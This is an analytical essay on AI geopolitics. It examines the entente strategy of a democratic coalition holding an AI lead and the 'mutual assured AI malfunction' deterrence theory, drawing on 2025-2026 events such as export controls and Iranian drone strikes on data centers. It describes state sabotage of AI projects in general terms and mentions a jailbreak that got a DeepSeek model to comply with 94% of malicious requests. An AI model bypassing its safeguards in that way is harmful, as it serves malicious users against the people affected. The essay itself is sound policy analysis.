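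## Did the United States and its allies act as the coalition that entente requires?

The entente strategy needs a coalition of democracies to hold the lead in AI and use it, but the American lead of roughly seven months belongs to a few companies. In 2025 and 2026, Washington and its allies kept a good deal of equipment and computing power from China. However, they formed no real coalition, and no government used the lead to slow down or to win limits on AI from Beijing.

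### The plan, step by step

In a footnote to his October 2024 essay, Amodei credits the name "entente strategy" to a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly the same plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a blunter case four months earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*.

Both men expect even a short lead to matter enormously. Aschenbrenner compares it with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led force, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal that 20-to-30-year gap.

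Under entente, the coalition starts by securing its supply chain. Besides protecting chip production, Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their secrets and build their data centers in the United States, "not in dictatorships that offer easy money".

Entente next requires the coalition to scale up quickly. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei explains why more efficient training doesn't reduce the need for chips. Suppose a company spends $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of certain coding tasks, and better methods then halve the cost. Because a smarter model is worth so much, the company will still spend $10 million or more to train one instead of keeping the savings. Amodei therefore expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely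 happen in 2026 or 2027.

The third step is to deny rivals those chips. Amodei argued that if China also got millions of them, the world would be "bipolar", with very powerful AI in both countries, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. He thought only well-enforced export controls could determine which outcome occurred.

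The coalition also shares AI's benefits with countries that support it. Amodei likens this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that helped other countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes.

The last step in Aschenbrenner's plan is to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept safety rules and limits on who may build it. He wanted a lead of about two years by then, partly so that the leader could stop for six months to make its AI safe without losing its lead. A six-month stop would cut a two-year lead to 18 months and today's seven-month lead to one month, and it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

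### Objections and replies

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the plan fails at the second step. In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he argues that if the West races for a decisive lead, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides lose if either builds it. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system.

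Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI that met them. AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk and show that it was low enough. The United States and China would then have a shared interest in pressing other countries to adopt the same standards. This plan has made little progress either, since American reviews of new models were still voluntary in October 2026.

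A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. If racing raised the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points and cut the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by 20, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should favor racing. They should oppose it if the numbers were reversed, but nobody can reliably estimate either number.

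Another objection is that seeking dominance invites attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if governments believe AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it, especially a rival that can't credibly promise not to use it for dominance. Aschenbrenner largely agrees, and expects a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's data centers before the enemy gains a permanent lead. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely.

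Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative is worse. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that being months behind could mean being behind forever. He argues that the arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who built a few more gained little. An AI treaty would lack that stability if a lead of a few months were decisive, because a cheater could gain everything. He would offer China a deal partly to head off a desperate attack. But he would make the offer only once China was sure to lose, and a government that sees defeat coming has the most reason to attack just before then. China would also have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country about to become far stronger.

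Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues instead that a close race leads companies to release models sooner and test them less, and makes governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common trick was used to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a good reason to want the more careful side ahead, but it doesn't answer Tegmark, who thinks neither side is careful enough. Anthropic also makes its money from the rapid scaling that the strategy recommends.

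Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report another argument for speed. Researchers may need highly capable models to learn how to control them, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety research too. That may well be true of some research, but the argument supports building a powerful model and then studying it for a while, which a close race makes difficult.

Some strategists would rather not depend on a lead at all. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops. They say explicitly that their strategy is not for winning the race.

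### Did the coalition exist?

The nearest thing to a membership list was the AI Diffusion Rule, which Joe Biden's Commerce Department issued a week before he left office in January 2025. It sorted the world into three groups:

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands, France and Canada | Almost unlimited |
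| **Second** | Most of the world, including Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| **Third** | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The rule matched the entente strategy closely. A country in the second group could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and shared values. American cloud companies could exceed the national limits if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one second-group country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

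But Washington had drawn up the list on its own, and the list offended many of the countries a coalition would want. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second group, including Poland, a NATO ally on Russia's border. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The criticism was fair, but the department offered no other general terms for countries to earn access to chips.

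Washington made separate deals instead. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that same week, the United States and the Emirates announced a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a tenth of that number in total through 2027. The first approvals, in November 2025, were smaller. The Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to receive up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so G42's share alone exceeded the rule's limit for the whole country.

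The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are monarchies, and Aschenbrenner had warned against building data centers in such places. Supporters of the deals argued that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from Huawei, and American companies were to run most of the computing power in Abu Dhabi. Amodei's plan allows for such partners to some extent. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the coalition should start with democracies and gradually admit less natural partners that met its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. The Gulf deals came with security conditions, but nobody announced a similar ban.

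Washington was meanwhile quarreling with the democracies that supply the chip industry. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 24% on Japan, 20% on the European Union and 32% on Taiwan, though he exempted chips. Later deals brought the rates down to around 15%. In January 2026 he threatened new tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, and dropped the threat four days later. All eight had been in the Diffusion Rule's first group. None of these governments is known to have loosened its controls on China in response, so the disputes did not break up existing cooperation, but they did give allies a reason to worry about relying on American AI.

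The administration's own attempt at a coalition was Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to protect the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its nonbinding declaration at the start, and Qatar, the Emirates and India joined within about two months. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing, and Taiwan took part only as a guest, so the two places that matter most to making advanced chips were not among the founders. Pax Silica is a real effort at the first step of the entente strategy, but its members have not agreed on how to develop powerful AI or what to ask of China.

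Other allies have turned to agreements without the United States. On November 9, 2026, six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Amodei's June essay had listed this kind of coordination on AI's risks among the coalition's main tasks, but the United States, which has nearly all of the best models, did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

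Washington had partners for particular purposes, but no group jointly held a lead and could set terms. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, likewise found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had given the US government the job of mobilizing the democracies, "regardless of the Administration", in *The Project*, another chapter of his series. Perhaps the best evidence that no such group existed is that in June 2026, 20 months after he first proposed the coalition, Amodei wrote that democracies "should seek to form" one.

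### Did the allies keep key inputs from China?

Allied controls on chipmaking equipment were more successful, and older than any of these groups. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked ASML from shipping them to China since 2019. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to go further. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind that can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer several times. It extended the requirement to more models a year later.

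These controls left large gaps. China bought about half of ASML's machines by value in the first half of 2024, mostly older models that needed no license. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, 66% more than in 2022. Most of these sales were legal. The committee also found that differences between the three countries' rules let some suppliers sell equipment that others could not. Anthropic wants the allies to restrict more DUV machines and to stop servicing the ones China already has. Factories can't run these machines for long without the maker's parts and engineers.

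Even so, the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could probably make ample AI chips within a few years despite the controls, and that electric power would be the main limit on the largest data centers. So far, China has instead had plenty of power but too few chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced a working chip. Beijing's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

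The United States and its allies had less success keeping finished chips out of China, even apart from the H200s that Washington offered to sell. Amodei argued in January 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide even $10 billion. His figures for DeepSeek, about $1 billion for 50,000 chips, imply a price of about $20,000 each. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, equal to 660,000 H100s, would be worth about $13 billion. Anthropic itself cites a case in which prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers.

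Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, which could already count as the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to keep it from getting. But those chips are divided among many companies, whereas he expected several American companies to have millions each. China is therefore somewhere between the two worlds he described, with enough computing power to stay within months of the frontier but far too little to match the United States.

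Much of the allies' cooperation was not fully voluntary. When Washington restricted the fast memory used in AI chips in December 2024, it claimed authority over memory made in South Korea because the factories use American technology. It exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from a similar claim over chipmaking equipment because their governments had their own controls. In 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American equipment rules. Amodei called it a good first step. This pressure works as long as a few allied companies have no competitors. But it doesn't make their governments want the same things as Washington, and it gives them a reason to use less American technology.

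### Did anyone use the lead?

The clearest case of using a lead for safety came from a company, Anthropic. In April 2026 it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is roughly what the strategy's supporters had in mind, since a company with a competitor a week behind would have gained much less time. But the time went toward fixing ordinary software rather than learning how to control more powerful AI.

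The US government did nothing comparable. Aschenbrenner had expected the leading country to feel safe enough to slow down, but when company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump treated any delay as a threat to the US lead. His supporters could answer that a seven-month lead is too short to risk. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. But a government can always want a longer lead before it slows down, and none of the strategy's sources specifies who decides when the lead is long enough.

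Washington did not use the lead to bargain over AI either. It asked for money and magnets in return for chips, rather than inspections or limits on training. By keeping chip controls off the agenda in September 2026, it also gave up the chance to offer looser controls in return for safety commitments.

Anthropic argues that the United States has the best chance of working with China on safety when the American lead is large. The September agreement is mild evidence that a large lead isn't needed to start talks, since Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while its best models were only months behind. We still don't know whether China would accept real limits from a much weaker position, because the United States has not had the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted or made the offer he described.

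## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to deter a race to superintelligence?

The risk that a bid for dominance will invite an attack counts against the entente strategy. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their own strategy based on that risk, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

### Why a rival would attack

Hendrycks and colleagues think an American superintelligence would threaten China's survival whether or not its makers kept control of it. Their argument can therefore persuade both people who think AI can be controlled and people who don't.

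An American promise to use the system peacefully wouldn't help much, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that Russia, for one, would not be reassured by such a promise.

The danger becomes acute with an intelligence recursion. In Hendrycks and colleagues' example, 10,000 AIs doing research at 100 times human pace would do as much work in a year as a million people, or about 200 times the research staff of the top AI companies. Experiments would still take computing time, which is one reason to assume that AI progress would speed up only tenfold, but even that would turn a lead of months into one of years.

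Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that such a gap will open, because progress has been fairly steady so far and China could steal the leading model's weights. An anonymous commenter defending MAIM under their article accepts that a small and stable gap gives nobody much reason to attack, but adds that stealing the weights is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the gap.

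### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible attacks in order of escalation. Spies first find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers then tamper with the training, so that the finished model performs badly and its makers may not know why. If that fails, the attacker can sabotage the data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it, which the victim is bound to notice. Missile strikes come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Finally, the attacker can threaten targets unrelated to AI.

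Delaney lists grimmer possibilities, including hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, assassinating researchers, and setting off a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck its electronics.

Defending a frontier project against all this is difficult. No country can reliably shield a large building from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. The owner would have trouble cooling it and replacing its chips, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. A rival could also attack during construction, and a competitor that spent its money on chips instead of fortification would pull ahead.

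For these reasons Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the existing situation and not just a proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and can do so without believing in superintelligence. This is a good reason to think the options for sabotage exist, but a much weaker reason to think a president would use them.

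### Keeping the threat stable

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures to keep a crisis from escalating. Governments would tell each other in advance which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond, and would leave ordinary AI services alone. They would improve their cyberattacks so that nobody had to start with missiles, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also open their projects to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project obeys the rules. They would avoid fortifying data centers, because a rival could take that as preparation for a breakout.

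The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track AI chips somewhat as they track nuclear material, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards in models the public can use. To stay competitive, the United States would make more chips at home in case it lost access to Taiwan's, build more drones, and attract skilled immigrants.

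These parts may not fit together. A country that competes hard builds bigger data centers and better AI researchers, and a rival has to judge from outside whether that country is just competing or bidding for dominance.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
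|---|---|---|
| **What brings a response** | A missile launch, which sensors detect within minutes | A project's progress, which rivals have to estimate |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
| **What the response does** | Destroys the attacker's cities | Delays or disables a project |
| **What keeps the balance stable** | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that stay exposed to attack |
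| **Cost of waiting too long** | Limited, because the weapons survive | Possibly total, because a superintelligence might block the attack |

Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that made MAD work, including a clear red line, certain attribution and a retaliatory strike that almost surely succeeds. They find that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them. They also point out that a nuclear weapon stays inert in its silo, so a country can keep it for decades without using it, but an advanced AI might not stay where its owner put it.

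Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard because MAIM doesn't rely on threats of retaliation, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. They compare it with American action to stop Iran's nuclear program. Their reply answers the points on the list that concern retaliation. The comparison with Iran is less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

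The reply also doesn't answer a deeper objection. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 RAND essay by Mazarr, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War rivals avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes for enforcement. A leader who was unsure whether an attack was coming could usually wait safely under MAD, but a leader who is unsure about a rival's project may lose everything by waiting under MAIM. That pushes both sides toward acting on poor information.

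### Is there a line to draw, and time to act on it?

The most systematic critique is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis. It starts from the conditions that any successful deterrent must meet. The threatening country must be able to announce a red line and see when someone crosses it. The line must be placed so that nobody can do the dangerous thing without crossing it. The threat must be believable, and the threatened harm must be greater than what the other side stands to gain.

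Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is a recursion, which companies could approach in very small steps. A company whose AI did 99% of the research, with a few employees approving experiments, would not have crossed the line. MIRI adds that AI abilities tend to advance together. A company that trains a better programming model to sell also gets a better AI researcher, and can't predict how much better.

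Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Delaney similarly argues that although nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, Russia is still more cautious than it would be if nothing ever happened to its jets.

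Both examples show that vague threats can deter, but they involve events everyone can see, a power outage and a jet appearing on radar. A vague line around an activity inside a company's computers is harder to respect and enforce, because the two governments may disagree about the facts as well as the rule.

The other problem is time. MIRI notes that some people think a recursion could finish before a rival noticed it and responded. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If spies need two months to confirm that a recursion has begun and leaders need another month to decide, a project running at ten times the normal pace will have made 30 months of ordinary progress before the rival acts. The rival would still have 21 months to act if the recursion took two calendar years to reach superintelligence,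 but would be too late if it took three months. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore works for the slower part of the range they cite but not for the faster part.

They fall back on the argument that inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. This comes close to conceding the point, because MIRI also wants earlier lines, for example on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Satellites and inspectors can detect both activities. But an early line would forbid much of what American and Chinese companies already do for profit, so the two governments would have to agree to something much like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

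### Can a rival see the project, and must it say who attacked?

Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI. Wildeford and Delaney expect monitoring to become harder if developers hide their data centers or train one model across many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this difficulty its central objection to MAIM. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead.

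Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these problems come from the race itself. Governments that can't see each other's projects will be nervous with or without MAIM, and they would be better off with agreed warnings and inspections. It is fair to ask critics to compare MAIM with a real alternative. But the argument is less convincing as a defense of open threats, because a government that has announced it will attack under certain conditions has to keep judging whether those conditions have been met.

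MIRI also observes that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a country leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the country may not know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and add inspections later, which avoids the problem only while the companies' security stays poor. Delaney concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want American laboratories to reach RAND's highest security level.

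Wildeford and Delaney argue that advanced AI could hide who was behind an attack. Part of this objection doesn't apply to MAIM, because they are describing attacks carried out with AI, while MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that attribution doesn't matter anyway, because a company that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur is.

They are right that an anonymous attack can stop a training run. But they also want early, mild attacks to serve as a warning to the racing country that it has gone too far, and an anonymous attack can't do that. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software bug, they will fix the bug and try again. If Washington suspects the wrong country, it may retaliate against Beijing for something Moscow did. This isn't far-fetched, because Delaney thinks, as do Hendrycks and Khoja, that Russia, which can't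 compete at the frontier, may have more reason than China to attack.

### What does the racer lose, and what might the attacker start?

In a 2025 RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a country loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and the attack succeeds. If the two losses are equal, racing is the better choice whenever the attack might fail.

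A country that stops voluntarily probably loses less than one that is sabotaged, because it keeps its data centers, existing models and customers, while a serious attack may destroy all three. But MIRI doubts that most attacks would do so much damage. Developers watch training runs closely and save copies as they go, so if they discover three weeks of tampering, they can return to an earlier copy and lose about three weeks of work. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis knows of, the two sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop any of them.

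Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined racer. The racer would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods if those were most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its data centers and refused to talk, everyone would know what it intended, and other countries could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

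The claim that sabotage slows a racer is reasonable, and even a short delay matters when the lead is only about seven months. But the original theory predicted a stronger effect, that no country would dare to start racing. The "next steps" would have to mean harsher attacks or threats against things other than AI. As MIRI puts it, MAIM would then have moved from denial, which makes a project fail, to punishment, which makes the country suffer for trying and is the more dangerous kind of deterrence.

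The critics have the stronger argument on escalation, where the example of the American generals counts against Hendrycks and Khoja. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If that threat has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep China from attacking the power supply of an American data center. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance later than nuclear war now.

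Rehman and colleagues also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that stopping it is self-defense. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but it would have to do so before a recursion began, and training a large model is currently normal business, while bombing a data center is an act of war.

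### Alternatives proposed in 2026

Several researchers have since looked for stability without threats of attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so there would be no single moment when one country could disarm the rest. If so, neither side needs to strike early. Neither could do so effectively anyway, because the other country has hundreds of targets that matter to AI, and only nuclear weapons could destroy them all.

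Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up technically, and make its society harder to damage. They would also hide, disperse and defend their data centers. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

A government can't follow both this advice and MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and think a hidden, fortified race would lead to panic, while Mazarr thinks the vulnerability itself would. Who is right depends largely on how fast AI progresses. If progress is gradual, a protected project isn't very alarming. If recursive self-improvement can produce a decisive advantage within a year, a rival that can't see or reach the project has good reason to assume the worst.

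Patell and Guest would try to reduce the rival's fear directly. China would have to believe three things before it took extreme action: that AI can give one country overwhelming power, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy China's government. Suppose Beijing thinks each is 50% likely, given the ones before. It would then put the chance of disaster at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If American promises and safeguards halved the third probability, the chance would fall to about 6%. Beijing would only have to trust Washington enough to judge that a war was the greater risk.

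Experts differ widely on how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and a group of RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Rendall and colleagues find reasons to doubt that one would happen, but note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Delaney's estimate

In a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney reduces MAIM to three claims and gives each a probability. In the example, the United States is in the lead and China is the attacker, though the roles could be reversed.

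China must first expect that an unrivaled American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. Delaney puts the probability that China expects this at about 0.7. If it does, it must also carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, which Delaney puts at 0.6. The strategic case for attacking looks strong, but a government would find such a step hard to take. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney also puts this at 0.6, because most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world.

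Multiplying the three gives 0.252, or about 25%. The same numbers also show what happens the rest of the time:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| **China doesn't expect to lose its power** | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| **China expects it but doesn't attack effectively** | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| **China attacks and the United States refuses to yield** | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| **China attacks and the United States yields** | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

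For every three cases in which China's attacks work, there are two in which the United States carries on despite them. Any of the latter could lead to nuclear war, though not all would.

The total is sensitive to small changes. Adding 0.1 to each probability raises it from 25% to 39%, and subtracting 0.1 lowers it to 15%. The claims also affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The estimate may also miss the best case for MAIM, in which Washington sees the danger early and never races, so China has no need to attack.

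### Will it happen, and should it?

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rival powers will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any bid for superintelligence. They also recommend that governments preserve this situation and make it more stable. Critics have often treated these as one claim, but the recommendation could be bad even if the prediction is true, because the attacks might lead to nuclear war. It could also be good even if the prediction is false today, as long as governments could be persuaded to adopt it.

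The recommendation depends on what would happen otherwise. Delaney compares a war, a slowdown negotiated under threat of attack, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. For illustration, suppose safe AI under American dominance has a value of 1, safe AI shared with China has a value of 0.8, and nuclear war and loss of control each have a value of 0. If a slowdown gives researchers a 90% chance of making AI safe, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. But attacks lead to a slowdown only if the United States yields, and Delaney puts the probability of that at 0.6. On the harsh assumption that every refusal ends in nuclear war, the expected value of attacking is 0.6 × 0.72, or about 0.43.

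Two people may agree completely about how Beijing and Washington would behave and still disagree about whether they want China to attack. Someone who thinks a race has a 50% chance of producing safe AI would value it at 0.5 and prefer no attack, while someone who puts that chance at 20% would prefer an attack, even at a 40% risk of nuclear war.

Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should now want the American government to favor remote, exposed data centers and more Chinese awareness of the dangers of superintelligence. Those who prefer an American race should instead want hardened data centers, a firm threat to retaliate, and promises that calm China's fears. Both groups have reason to fund research on AI safety, which would shorten any pause, and on verifying agreements, which would make a pause possible.

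## Did events bear out the premises of mutual assured AI malfunction?

The deterrence strategy works only if governments can watch and attack a rival's AI project, and if the threat makes the rival hold back. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide good evidence that such attacks are possible, but very little that any government plans one. There is no clear sign that an AI company has slowed down for fear of being attacked.

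### Data centers under fire

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed drones. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. (Russia had fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center in 2022, according to Microsoft.) More strikes followed:

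| Date in 2026 | Target | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **March 1** | Two Amazon sites in the Emirates | Iran |
| **March 1** | Amazon in Bahrain, damaged by a drone that landed nearby | Iran, perhaps not on purpose |
| **March 11** | Data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran | Apparently the United States or Israel |
| **April 1** | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran |
| **April 2** | Oracle in Dubai | Iran, according to its state media |
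| **July 21** | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran |

Amazon said the March strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). Banking, payment and ride-hailing services in the Gulf went down for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The effects were worse at the Bahrain site, where satellite images showed extensive damage by August. Amazon's status page had by then shown a disruption in the region for months, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman).

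Iran attacked the Gulf data centers mostly with cheap drones. Data centers have fences, guards and cameras to stop intruders on the ground, but their cooling units and generators stand in the open. An analyst quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker who destroys enough cooling units can shut down the whole site without touching the chips. An insurance executive told Goldman that owners can do little to harden such buildings against bombs and drones. The Gulf sites were vulnerable to weapons much simpler than the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

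### What the Gulf strikes leave open

Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It is not an AI power, and the Amazon sites it hit were ordinary cloud data centers, not known to train frontier models. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from America's Gulf allies, disrupt daily life, and find out whether the sites mattered to its enemies' armed forces. The sites may also have been convenient targets, since Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain and also hit airports and hotels.

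Iran was already at war when it attacked the Gulf data centers, but China would have to decide whether an American AI project was worth starting a war over if it wanted to bomb one in peacetime. It would also have to reach Texas or Tennessee, while the Gulf sites are a short flight from Iran. American sensors can't tell whether an incoming intercontinental missile carries a nuclear warhead, so even a conventional strike could bring a nuclear response. Smuggled drones would carry less of this risk. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones launched from trucks parked nearby. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it had already been fighting Ukraine for more than three years.

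The strikes also show how little an attacker may know about its target. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any work for the American or Israeli military. Cloud companies don't publish lists of who uses which building, and they can move work from one to another. A government trying to stop an intelligence recursion would have a harder job, because it would need to know which buildings the AI researchers were using, not just which company owned them.

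The damage might not last long enough, either. Delaney, in estimating how likely MAIM is to work, counts an attack only if it delays American AI by at least six months. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built its first Colossus data center, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days in 2024. A company with money, spare electricity and a supply of chips could therefore replace one destroyed site in about four months, and could use its other sites in the meantime. Its American competitors would carry on as before. If China had to set back three leading companies and had, for illustration, an independent 70% chance against each, its chance of setting back all three would be only 34%. A campaign against power lines or chip supplies might affect them all at once, but it would look much more like the start of a general war.

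### Hackers in each other's networks

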